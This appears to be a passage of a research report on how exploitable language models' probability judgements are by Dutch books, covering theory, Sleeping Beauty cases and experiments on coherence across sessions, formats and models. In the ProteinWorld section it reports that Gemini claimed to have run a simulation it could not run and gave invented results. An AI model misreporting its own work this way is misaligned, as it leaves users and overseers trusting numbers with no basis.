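Suppose half of the texts about a claim A come from authors who assert it and half from authors who deny it. Authors who assert A write formally 70 per cent of the time and informally 30 per cent of the time. For authors who deny A, the percentages are reversed. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the author of a formal text asserts A is

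$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.7$$

The same calculation gives 0.3 for an informal text, so a perfect predictor gives A a probability of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.3 when asked informally. Its answers are coherent within each style, but a bettor who buys one ticket on A at 0.3 and sells one at 0.7 makes a sure profit of 0.40. More generally, if each group uses its typical style with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ (so $\rho$ is 0.4 in this example), the bettor makes $\rho$ in total, or $\rho/2$ per unit of gross stake.

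More data or a larger model would not remove the difference, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the correct predictions. A predictor that ignored style would assign 0.5 both times and be safe from this bettor. But its average penalty, measured with natural logarithms, would be about 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the perfect predictor, so training rewards the model for learning the pattern that makes it exploitable.

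This weakens the argument that strong optimisation removes exploitable beliefs, because the objective never compares the prices of one claim in two contexts. However, the theorem describes a pure text predictor, and developers train models further before releasing them as assistants. Dragonevskiy found price differences between formats in released models, but acknowledges that this does not test the theorem.

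Dragonevskiy agrees that the predictor makes no error of Bayesian reasoning, because style in the training text is evidence about the author's opinion. But he argues that people who put questions to a deployed model choose their own style, and their choice is no evidence about whether A is true. The training objective contains no information about which ways of asking are equivalent, so training on it cannot make the model treat them alike. He blames the mismatch between an objective that rewards imitating authors and a use that requires answering questions.

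The reply is convincing for claims that have nothing to do with the user. The figures 0.7 and 0.3 conflict as probabilities that A is true, but not as predictions about what authors will write. If formal writers are experts whose opinions deserve more weight, the model has learned this from its training text and can use it in every session, so it should raise its price for A for informal users too.

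### Which sessions count as one party?

A Dutch book is a sure loss to somebody, so it matters whose money is at stake. Suppose two people ask the model for the probability of A in separate sessions, get 0.7 and 0.3, and each bet their own money at that price. A bettor sells the first person a bet that pays 1 if A is true, and buys the same bet from the second. One of them gains 0.30 and the other loses 0.70, but which one loses depends on whether A is true, so neither faces a sure loss. If the same company makes both trades, however, it loses 0.40 whether or not A is true.

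Lawyers face a similar problem when they decide who is responsible for what AI agents do. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, alongside systems from other companies. Some of these systems end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which groups AI instances into lasting agents with coherent goals. Thin identity is often enough to establish who pays for a Dutch book, but thick identity matters more for showing that an agent's beliefs are defective. The article also proposes a new kind of corporation, owned by humans and run by AI systems that share its assets. All the systems trading for such a corporation would be one counterparty, even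 if they ran on different models.

Game theorists have another reason to group sessions together. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that it can be useful to treat many running copies of one program as a single agent with imperfect recall, one that can lack information it had earlier or has elsewhere. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe how a team whose members can't communicate can be modelled in the same way. A developer who chooses how a model will respond in every session is planning for such an agent. The plan can include different actions in different sessions. For example, a recommendation system may learn more by showing different content on different phones. But a plan with different actions is no reason to assign different probabilities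 to the same claim.

Sometimes the forgetting is deliberate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe a medical AI system that screens blood donors and then has to delete what it learned about the people it rejected. If two sessions hold different confidential records, their prices should differ where those records are relevant, and the system may be unable to reconcile the prices without revealing something private. The law of one price is more reasonable where no session has relevant evidence that the others lack. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, the model could answer 0.5 in both sessions without the sessions communicating.

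### Sleeping Beauty's bets

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the philosophical literature in 2000, how many times someone prices a bet depends on the outcome of the bet. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she is asked how confident she is that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer one half, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" answer one third, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. The dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) defends one half and argues that thirders are the ones open to a Dutch book.

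Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives these figures for it:

| Beauty's purchase | Net result if heads | Net result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday: pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 on heads | +10 | −10 |
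| Tuesday: the same purchase as on Monday | Asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A thirder would refuse the heads ticket at 10, because her credence of one third makes it worth only 6.67 to her. Hitchcock also described a book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty buys a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on heads, and on Monday she buys one for 20 that pays 30 on tails. She spends 35 and collects 30 however the coin lands. But the bettor has to know that it is Monday to offer the tails ticket only once, and Beauty doesn't know that. If the bettor offered it at every awakening, she would gain 5 on tails. Hitchcock considers only the book against halfers a fair test, because a bettor could carry it out while sleeping, waking and forgetting alongside her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the halfer's loss doesn't reflect her beliefs alone, since the coin also determines how many losing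 bets she makes.

Similar cases can arise for a model with many users. Suppose a website is equally likely to be up or down. If it is up, one person asks the model whether it is down. If it is down, two people ask, in separate sessions that look exactly alike. Before anyone asks, the model prices "the website is down" at 0.50. The safe price within a session depends on how many sessions the bettor trades in:

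- If the price in a session is also 0.50, a bettor can sell the model one and a half tickets beforehand for 0.75, then buy one ticket in every session. This makes a sure profit of 0.25.
- If the price in a session is two thirds, a bettor can buy one ticket beforehand for 0.50 and sell one for 0.67 in only one session, even if there are two. This makes a sure profit of about 0.17.

No single price is safe from both bettors. The model could protect itself from both by quoting an interval in each session, buying at no more than 0.50 and selling at no less than 0.67. Hitchcock's rule would exclude the bettor who trades in only one session, because that bettor must be able to tell the sessions apart. But in practice, someone outside the system may well be able to observe several sessions at once. An evaluator therefore has to specify how many sessions a bettor can reach and how many claims they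 can combine.

### When copies lose despite sound probabilities

Halfers can escape Hitchcock's book by using evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it indicates about the agent's other choices. As Kai Draper and Joel Pust noted in 2008, such a halfer assumes that if she buys the heads ticket now, she also buys it at any other awakening. Buying would therefore lose her 20 on tails and gain her only 10 on heads, so she refuses. Causal decision theory counts only what the present action causes. In 2010, Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who use evidential decision theory and thirders who use causal decision theory are both immune to Dutch books in such cases. Both groups count the extra awakening once, halfers in the payoffs and thirders in the probabilities.

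Conitzer showed that Briggs's result depends on Beauty having the same information every time she wakes. One version of his counterexample involves no memory loss. Two Beauties, White and Black, think alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. The chance that only White wakes is one in four, the chance that only Black wakes is the same, and otherwise both wake. Beforehand, they can pay 20 from the account for a ticket worth 42 if only one of them wakes. Each one who wakes can then pay 24 from the account for a ticket worth 33 if both wake. If they accept every offer, the account loses 2 whatever happens, because it gains 22 and loses 24 if only one wakes, and loses 20 and gains 9 twice if both do.

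When White wakes, her credence that Black is awake too should be two thirds. At that credence the ticket is worth 22, so a causal decision theorist refuses to pay 24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that Black, who thinks just as she does, will make the same choice if awake. She sees a two in three chance of gaining 18 for the account and a one in three chance of losing 24. That is an average gain of 4, so she accepts, and so does Black.

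Two copies of one program with a shared account fit this description closely. Conitzer treats the case as evidence against evidential decision theory, although he is less certain that a sure loss shows irrationality in two agents than in one. The sure loss arises only because the Beauties' decision rule leads them to pay more for a ticket than it is worth by their own probabilities. If they had traded at exactly those probabilities, paying 21 for the ticket bought beforehand and 22 for each later one, they would have lost 1 if only one woke and gained 1 if both did.

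## How exploitable are the probabilities of current models?

Researchers measure the incoherence of language models by asking for probabilities on related claims and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other. The profit a bettor could guarantee from these inconsistencies ranges from almost nothing to a large fraction of the stake. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked, especially whether the model's earlier answers were in its context.

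Zhu and Griffiths (2024) made one of the early measurements of coherence in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They combined a model's probability judgements in ways for which probability theory fixes the result, and also asked for the same judgement repeatedly. The combined results often differed from the required value, with systematic errors like those people make. Repeated answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) turned checks of this kind into a measure of the profit a bettor could guarantee against an AI forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 0.6 chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election, a bettor can guarantee a profit of at least 0.10 per unit of gross stake.

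Paleka and colleagues checked selected relations between forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar instead fixed a list of claims and looked for the most profitable Dutch book of any kind on those claims.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. For each of these 100 stock-days, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, without the company's name. They asked it how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given part of that scale. Cutting the scale at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which can be combined into 14 claims that are neither impossible nor certain. They put each claim to the model in a separate session, as if 14 different users had each asked one question.

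Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. On average, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.0021 per unit of gross stake against it. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could account for no more than 0.00005.

The prices of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 quoted at the start of this report, which give a bettor a sure gain of 0.0111, come from an unusually incoherent set of answers. Raising the two lower prices by 0.0111 each and lowering the highest by 0.0111 would make the three consistent.

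The other 14 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was the lowest of all 15, although several of the others were much newer. The highest was 0.199, against Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundred times as much.

The models differed far less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. All 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Much of each model's error was unavoidable because next-day returns are very hard to predict. Even a large conflict among a model's probabilities may also have little effect on the average. If the guaranteed profit is 0.2, moving to the nearest coherent prices is certain to lower the total squared error by at least 0.04, but over 14 claims a reduction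 of 0.04 improves the Brier score by only about 0.003.

The more coherent models were still usually more accurate. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Greater general ability could produce both coherence and accuracy, so the correlation does not show that coherence makes a model accurate. Some models also had training data from after the test dates, which may have improved their Brier scores.

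### Related claims and irrelevant remarks

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the claims had more logical connections. In one experiment, the model saw the histories of two stocks and gave probabilities for 14 claims about each stock and 16 about both together, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest". Adding the joint claims raised a bettor's guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average.

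Adding claims can never lower the guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. Each list had four claims about single ranges and four joint claims. In the "linked" lists, the joint claims covered every way one of the single claims could come true, so their prices had to add up to its price. In the "dispersed" lists, the joint claims were spread across different single claims and did not add up to any of them. Guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked lists, and about 0.002 higher in a similar comparison of claims about two days. A good result on loosely connected claims may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would do on closely connected ones that nobody asked about.

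Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The worst were a note expressing optimism and one guessing that the probability was around 70 per cent.

A small bias can produce an effect of that size. Suppose a model would price a claim at 0.40 and its negation at 0.60, but the user's guess moves each price a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The prices become 0.43 and 0.61, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit of gross stake. The user's opinion might be evidence about the stock, but it cannot justify raising the probability of both the claim and its negation.

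Relevant information did not reliably make the model more coherent either. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but telling it to count those returns itself, start from the proportions and then apply its judgement made it much less coherent. Naming the company slightly increased a bettor's guaranteed profit, and adding a news headline greatly increased it.

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Averaging the repetitions therefore reduced a bettor's guaranteed profit only modestly. The experiments on wording and context all tested this model on stock returns, so other models might react differently, and the ranking of the 15 models might change with the wording.

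### One session or many

The same model was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 claims in a single query. The remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. Asking about a claim and its negation together also improved coherence, but asking about two less closely related claims together reduced it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and the economy. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios. Ten scenarios paired a claim with its negation, ten paired two wordings of the same claim, and ten asked about a series of six increasingly demanding thresholds. These are some of Gemini's answers from separate sessions, with the sure gain that each pair would give a bettor:

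| First claim | Second claim | Prices | Sure gain per unit of gross stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | A candidate who is not a Democrat wins it | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | Russia controls at least 75% | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.10 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | China does not | 0.35 and 0.88 | 0.115 |
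| Direct conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027 | The death toll reaches four figures | 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.035 |

When each question had its own session, more than half of the scenarios contained a conflict for almost every combination of model and scenario type. When the questions came one after another in the same session, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma.

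The high rate across sessions is less alarming than it looks, because Filbry and colleagues counted every conflict, however small, and failed a whole series of thresholds if one pair was out of order. Some of the paired wordings also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's prices of 0.70 for "block" and 0.60 for "strike down" could be coherent. Gemini's 0.30 and 0.35 are harder to defend, because a rule that a court strikes down is also blocked.

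Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting beliefs to draw on across sessions. The improvement within a session may require very little understanding. A model that can see it priced "a Democrat wins" at 0.50 only has to subtract that number from 1 to price the negation. The two prices are then consistent, but they may be no more accurate than prices given in separate sessions.

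Conflicts between sessions matter most when one system combines the answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied agents that send parts of a problem to different models. In one example, four specialists each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026. One of the sectors was "other", so exactly one of the four claims had to be true. None of the specialists knew that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 2.50. A bettor who sold the agent one ticket on each sector at those prices would collect 2.50 and pay out 1, for a sure gain of 1.50, or 0.375 per unit of gross stake.

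Each specialist model had produced only one probability, so none was inconsistent on its own. Across 1,876 groups of related questions split among four models, Kotawala found conflicts in 33 to 94 per cent of groups, depending on the logical relation between the questions. Conflicts were most common in groups where exactly one claim had to be true.

### Prices that depend on the format

Dragonevskiy measured how much a bettor could gain by putting the same claim to a model in different formats. His first experiment covered four small open-weight models, including three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He used 600 groups of related claims, some about real things, such as capitals and the heights of mountains, and some about fictional ones. Before starting, he decided to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model.

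All four medians were below 0.05, and he accepted the result for that measure. He then compared two of the formats with each other, a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, and looked separately at claims and their negations:

| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across the two formats | Median profit on negations, Russian / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 0.472 / 0.165 |
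| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.177 / 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 0.038 / 0.105 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.052 / 0.117 |

Although the medians within a format were low, the models' probabilities conflicted seriously on some types of claim. The highest possible profit from bets on a claim and its negation is 0.5 per unit of gross stake, which requires a model to be certain that both are true or certain that both are false. In Russian, the median profit against the smallest model was close to this maximum.

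The profits across formats fit Dragonevskiy's theorem about text prediction, though he found the pattern only after looking at the data. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse across formats than the 3-billion-parameter one, so performance did not improve steadily with size. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that some earlier studies found larger models broke the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

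Some apparent conflicts came from the experiment itself. Dragonevskiy took each price from the probabilities a model gave to the possible first words or word fragments of its answer. In one format, an option's letter label was also the start of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the model's answers, and he had to discard the whole first run. Another format gave answers that had little relation to those from the other two. His check that the model was giving a recognisable answer did not catch these errors. He noticed them because the prices differed so much between formats.

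Some differences between a model's probabilities in different contexts are not faults. Andrews suggests assigning the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, for each set of questions and testing coherence only within that role. It is unclear whether a model should give the same probabilities when playing two different characters.

### Coherence through overconfidence

In a later analysis, Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model's low median profit was partly due to extreme confidence. He scored the confidence of each answer from 0 (a probability of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). Almost all of the model's scores were close to 1, and the 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of claim. The smallest Qwen model's scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

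Extreme confidence makes many coherence tests easy to pass. A model that was certain of every claim put to it would assign probability 1 to each. It would therefore pass tests that compare two wordings of a claim, tests on A, B and "A and B", and tests on "X is taller than Y", "Y is taller than Z" and "X is taller than Z". It would fail only tests that pair a claim with its negation, because the two probabilities should sum to 1.

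However, when a very confident model gives inconsistent probabilities, the inconsistency can be close to the maximum. A bettor's median profit against the 7-billion-parameter model was zero on questions about capital cities and about which of two people was older. The median profits from negations and rewordings were 0.43 and 0.48 on questions about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer. Dragonevskiy interprets these as topics on which the model lacked reliable knowledge. Prices near 0.5 would have reflected that uncertainty.

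Not every model was overconfident. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as it should be. Dragonevskiy suspects that the Qwen models' overconfidence comes from how their developers trained them to follow instructions. Such differences in confidence can distort comparisons of coherence between models.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, dealt with this problem by comparing two systems on questions where their confidence was similar. One was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. For each of 160 short texts, exactly one of three labels was correct. The researchers asked both systems for the probability that a given label was correct and, separately, the probability that it was not.

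The probabilities in Jev's two answers should have added up to 1, but the average discrepancy was 0.064, which would give a bettor 0.032 per unit of gross stake. Qwen's average discrepancy was 0.293. On questions where both systems gave a label a similar probability, the discrepancy was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, so confidence did not explain Jev's advantage. Jev's discrepancies were largest where it was unsure, while Qwen's were nearly as large where it was confident as where it was unsure.

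Jev did worse when Li and colleagues compared all three labels. Its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, so a bettor who sold it all three tickets would gain about 0.047 per unit of gross stake. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly consistent probabilities to claims and their negations. That result would not guarantee coherence over three or more claims either.

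### Which number is the belief?

Li and colleagues obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The average miss of 0.293 comes from the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. These probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 0.74 on average, so a bettor would usually profit by buying both tickets. When they told the model to write down a probability instead, the average miss was 0.122 and the average sum was 1.05, so the bettor would more often sell both.

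Both methods used the same model weights and questions, so at least some of the incoherence came from the method of getting an answer. Neither method shows what the model believes, or whether it has any single belief about the claim. Anyone who uses the written probabilities in a product should test those, because a good result with first-word probabilities would not apply to them.

No model in any of these experiments had to honour its prices. Andrews and Sarkar added a note saying that the user had invested savings in the company, but the model still had nothing to lose. A model that knew its answer was a binding offer might check its prices more carefully, refuse to trade, or quote a lower price for buying than for selling. Researchers cannot tell which it would do by measuring stated probabilities.

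### The newest models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a harder kind of consistency. In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a newspaper, may be either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its record. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

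$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session. He then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer implied by its other numbers. A mismatch would allow a Dutch book using both ordinary and conditional tickets.

He measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 per cent, and a gap of 0.1 near a probability of 0.5 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persisted across wordings. The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because it gives more weight to large conflicts.

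| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, even though they could not see their other answers. All seven models did well on simple calculations where the problem supplied every probability. The largest gaps came from problems that described the evidence only in words and asked about several linked claims at once. On these problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.80 in log-odds, comparable to answering 0.50 one way and 0.69 the other.

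Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several of them should reduce its gap. Many of Gemini's conflicts persisted in all three wordings, so asking again would not remove them. The estimates of persistent gaps are rough because they come from only 57 problems. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate was zero, but the true value could be as high as 0.14.

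For every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's error was two to five times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Some of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. An evaluator can still use the gap to identify doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

Models that reasoned at greater length were no more coherent. The two best used the fewest tokens (the units of text a model processes). When Potash reworded one question, the wording that prompted more reasoning did not produce a smaller gap. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (2026), also report that step-by-step reasoning made models' confidence estimates more useful but not coherent. In their tests, models were less confident about the logically easier of two questions 31 per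 cent of the time, and common methods of improving calibration left such conflicts unchanged. In another version of the paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, they conclude that current models' confidence estimates cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities. Potash's results suggest that this conclusion is too sweeping for the best of the newer models.

Forecasting systems that do their own research seem to avoid most simple errors. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes nine agents that each read dozens of pages before making a forecast, and reports that the best agents rarely fail basic logical checks. But a set of forecasts can pass those checks and still make no sense. Suppose an agent gives an 8 per cent chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 per cent chance that it will invade Austria.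 No Dutch book is possible, but the two numbers imply a seven in eight chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia does invade another European country.

FutureSearch used an AI reviewer to find and correct implausible combinations of this kind, and measured how far the reviewer had to move each agent's forecasts. The average was 0.96 percentage points per question for the most consistent agent and 2.04 for the least. These were also the most and least accurate agents, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine agents was 0.85. Unlike guaranteed profit, this measure depends on the reviewer's judgement about what is plausible.

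### Updating on evidence

Reasoning makes a much bigger difference when a model has to calculate how evidence should change its probabilities. Filbry and colleagues built a test called ProteinWorld, in which a model identifies a fictional protein from laboratory measurements. The model receives the starting probabilities and a full description of how each protein behaves, so the researchers can compare its answer with the exact result of Bayes' theorem.

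One example has four equally likely proteins and a single measurement. The measurement has a likelihood of 0.354 if the protein is "Xylocorein", 0.012 if it is "Nebulase" and practically zero for the other two. Xylocorein should therefore get a probability of 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 and gave Nebulase 0.357. These add up to 1, so testing the final answers for Dutch books would not reveal the error. With reasoning, Gemma gave the correct 0.967 and 0.033.

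The same pattern held over longer series of experiments. Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested moved far from the exact answer after a few measurements. The models also chose which experiment to run next, so their mistakes led them to choose worse experiments. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian system did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma matched the ideal system throughout. The remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

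Filbry and colleagues also used the game of Twenty Questions, in which a model guesses an animal. No outside formula gives the probability of a "yes" for each animal, so they calculated what the model should conclude from its own answers about individual animals. Reasoning helped all three models here too, but less completely. The best of them remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Reasoning alone was not enough when ProteinWorld required a calculation with no exact formula. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one such case, after two measurements:

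| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini correctly recognised that it needed a simulation with random samples. It could not run one, but it described running one and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. Under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

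With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and every probability it gave was within 0.015 of the reference answer. The program worked because ProteinWorld specifies how likely each measurement is for each protein. Nobody can supply such figures for a question like who will win the 2028 election, so a model would have to estimate them itself before running a similar calculation.

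## When does a system that acts on its beliefs lose by them?

A language model that states probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A loses from this inconsistency only if its choices follow those probabilities, someone or something offers it the right combination of deals, and it accepts them all.

### From a stated probability to a choice

A model may not act on the probabilities it states. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this that need no assumptions about the model's preferences. They asked for a probability in one session and a decision about the same case in another. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, then among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict the truth. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards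 actions that make more sense if the claim is true. In medical diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions contained information about patients that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes a test that presents one decision in three ways. In the first, the model should order a kidney test if the chance of disease is above one third. In the second, missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, ordering the test is a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1), which is one third here, so all three versions should lead to the same choice. Weaker models often required a higher probability of disease before ordering the test when the choice was framed as a bet, but the strongest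 models mostly treated the three versions alike.

Reluctance to bet partly protects a weak model, because it has the same effect as a lower buying price. But other mismatches between belief and action are harmful. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports that models in a betting market often did not bet on the side their own beliefs favoured. If a system has coherent credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in not-A but pays 0.50 for a ticket on not-A, it has an expected loss of 0.20 by its own credences.

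In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models moving around simple grid worlds often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models would have earned more if they had played the best responses to their own beliefs about an opponent. An evaluator therefore needs to record the deals a system accepts as well as the probabilities it states.

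A person who approves each deal can also prevent a loss, but some developers have tried removing that check. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents negotiated sales of real goods for the company's employees without asking them to approve the terms.

### Bets without a bettor

Ordinary business decisions can combine into a Dutch book without anyone planning it, as they did when the farm's system bought two weather contracts. Suppose a company sells food at outdoor events and two of its departments use the same AI system. The stock department asks how likely Saturday is to be dry, and the system answers 0.7. A supplier charges 650 for ice cream that will sell for 1,000 if Saturday is dry and be worthless if it rains. The system therefore values the ice cream at 700 and orders it. In another session, the insurance department asks how likely rain is on Saturday, and the system answers 0.5.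 A policy that pays 1,000 if it rains costs 450. The system values the policy at 500 and buys it too.

The company has spent 1,100 and will receive 1,000 whatever the weather. With the nearest coherent probabilities, 0.6 for dry and 0.4 for rain, it would have valued the ice cream at 600 and the policy at 400, and bought neither.

Such conflicts can arise simply because the system reasons afresh in each session. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that when two models repeatedly estimated the same probability, about half the variation in their answers depended on which line of reasoning they had started with.

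Neither department's accounts would show the problem. If Saturday is dry, the stock department makes 350 and the insurance department spends 450 on unneeded cover, as often happens with insurance. If it is wet, the stock department loses 650 and the insurance department gains 550. The loss of 100 in either case appears only when someone adds the two accounts together.

The same accounts could result from sensible decisions. Suppose the company ordered the ice cream on Monday, when the chance of a dry day was 0.7, and a new forecast on Thursday lowered it to 0.5. The order is now expected to lose 150, so buying the policy is an improvement because it makes the loss a certain 100. An auditor can tell this case from the first only if they know what the system had learned by the time of each purchase.

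A deliberate bettor also chooses stakes that guarantee a profit, and ordinary trades rarely have such stakes by chance. If the policy cost 225 and paid 500, the company would gain 125 on a dry day and lose 375 on a wet one. If the true chance of a dry day were 0.6, the company would still lose 75 on average. In ordinary business, then, incoherence will often produce poor average results, which are hard to distinguish from the results of bad forecasting.

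### Rules that block a Dutch book

A developer could leave the system's probabilities as they are and restrict the deals it can make instead. The simplest rule is to refuse all bets, which worked well in one trial. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let six models trade real money for four weeks on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell tickets on future events. Five models lost between 0.09 and 2.68 per cent. The sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, had the best result because it made no trades and so lost nothing.

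But a system that refuses every bet also misses every good deal, and many decisions have no neutral option. A company that has ordered ice cream to sell and declines insurance against rain is still betting on dry weather, and a shop has to set prices for its goods.

A less drastic rule is to keep a margin between credences and prices. The system buys at a price d below its credence and sells at a price d above it, much as if it had an imprecise credence. The bettor then earns d less on each whole ticket, so a set of bets with a gross stake of 1 earns d less in every outcome. A guaranteed profit of G without the margin becomes G − d, or zero if d is at least G. For credences of 0.6 and 0.5, a margin of 0.05 lowers the buying prices to 0.55 and 0.45, so the bettor can no longer profit by selling the system both tickets.

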